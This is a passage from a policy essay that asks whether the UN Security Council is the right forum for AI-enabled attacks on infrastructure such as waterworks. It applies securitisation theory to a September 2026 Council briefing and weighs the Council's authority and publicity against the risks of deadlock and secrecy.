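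The fourth is that nobody has worked out how Article 39 applies to AI-enabled attacks. Council members have never discussed how many towns would have to lose water, or for how long, before they would call it a threat to the peace. Some vagueness is useful to them, because attackers could learn from a published threshold how much they could do without consequences. But with no guidance, each case would begin with an argument about whether the Council should be discussing it.

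Finally, the Center says the Council has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as predicting conflicts and monitoring sanctions. The Center regards this use of AI as the least contested place to start, though it has little to do with attacks on waterworks. Council members held an informal dialogue on it on 2 September 2026.

The Center concludes that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new body for AI, and that the Council should adapt what it has. It attributes the lack of progress mainly to a lack of political will. This explanation is persuasive for the country files and the expert briefings, which the Council could arrange next month. It is less persuasive for attribution, because intelligence agencies hold much of the evidence and have good reasons not to share it with fifteen governments, some of which may have ordered the attack.

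### What happens when people call something a security threat

Many dangers never reach the Council, and some that do are less deadly than those that don't. The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained this with a theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They studied how people come to treat a threat as a security matter, rather than how serious it really is.

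In securitisation theory, someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, such as a state or a people, and asks for emergency measures that would be unacceptable in ordinary politics, such as secrecy, conscription or a suspension of normal rules. This attempt is called a securitising move, and the issue is securitised only if the audience accepts it. The Council went through this whole process after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within 17 days it had ordered every state to freeze terrorists' money, without the years of negotiation that a treaty would have taken.

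The September 2026 briefing closely matches the theory's first step. Amodei spoke of a risk to humanity, and Bengio told members that the Council faced "an unprecedented threat", according to Reuters. Both had the standing that the theory says a speaker needs. The other steps are much harder to find. The speakers asked for testing standards, incident reports and narrow agreements, which are the ordinary tools of regulation, and for nothing like the order of 2001. The audience did not accept the claim as a whole either, since the United States refused to treat the danger as a reason for international control and Russia wanted each state to handle it alone. By the theory's test, the attempt to securitise AI in the Council has so far failed.

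In 2025 the American representative pushed in the opposite direction. He called "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress and said that too much regulation made it more likely that someone would use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He too was describing a grave threat, but one that came from regulators. The theory allows for this, because more than one actor can claim that survival is at stake, but it does not predict which of them will win.

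The theory fits attacks on infrastructure in another way. Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum, who applied it to cyber security in 2009, noticed that the argument often depends on a disaster that has not happened yet, in which one failure sets off many others. Guterres's remark about destruction "in minutes" is an example. They also noticed that the argument gives a lot of authority to technical experts, whose claims the audience can't check. The list of invited speakers is an example of this. The actual attacks of 2026 did not threaten any nation's survival. They were nuisances with a few serious local effects, and a government can deal with most of them by ordinary means.

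Securitisation theory can't show whether the warnings are true, because a real danger and an invented one can go through the same steps, and an audience can wrongly reject a real one. To find out, Council members would have to look at the tests and the intrusions themselves.

### Whether the Council is the right place

The first argument for involving the Council is that its meetings attract attention. Foreign ministers attend them and journalists report on them, more than they do for most technical bodies, including the UN's permanent forum on cyber security. Waterworks need that publicity more than AI does, because 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier.

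The Council's authority is a better reason to bring the matter there. Only the Council can impose a duty on all states without each of them ratifying a treaty. The Center on International Cooperation adds that the Council's debates can shape the law even when they produce no decision, because governments that keep repeating a principle in public, such as human control over weapons, help turn it into custom. This works if they repeat the same principle, but when the United States and Russia use each meeting to record their objections, those repeated objections are evidence that no custom exists.

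However, a security body may encourage the wrong kind of policy. Governments tend to give security problems to soldiers and intelligence services, who keep secrets and think about retaliation. The utilities that had trouble in July needed somebody to change passwords and disconnect modems, and to tell them quickly about attacks on their neighbours, which secrecy would prevent. Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo, a law professor, warned in the 2024 debate that some governments use cyber security as an "alibi" for shutting down the internet during conflicts. If the Council passed a resolution calling cyber attacks a threat to the peace, without specifying what states may do about them, it could also give those governments a better excuse.

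The most familiar objection is that the Council deadlocks. Stimson Center analysts saw some irony in a Council whose permanent members still reflect the world of 1945 trying to keep up with AI. The veto can also stop the Council from acting at all, as the cases in the table show. But the Council can still meet when it is deadlocked over sanctions, and a meeting alone can do some good if it forces a government to explain its conduct.

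Altman and Amodei run firms that sell the models under discussion, and rules that require expensive testing would be easier for them to follow than for a small competitor. Having their products discussed in the same chamber as nuclear weapons also flatters the companies. None of this shows that their warnings are false. Bengio gave the same warnings and criticised the companies for not slowing down, while Delangue argued against frightening people at all. But the Council heard from three AI companies and no utility, and an engineer from one of the waterworks in Minnesota would have given it a very different account of what needs fixing.

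The last objection is that a discussion of threats could turn into global governance of AI. Kratsios fears this because he does not want international bodies to restrain American companies. On cyber security, Egypt and Brazil worried instead that fifteen countries would write rules for all the others. Their objection is stronger, particularly for poorer states that will have to live with AI made elsewhere. It counts against using the Council to regulate how companies build models, but much less against holding a hearing after someone has cut off a city's water, because the Council was created to judge what one state has done to another.
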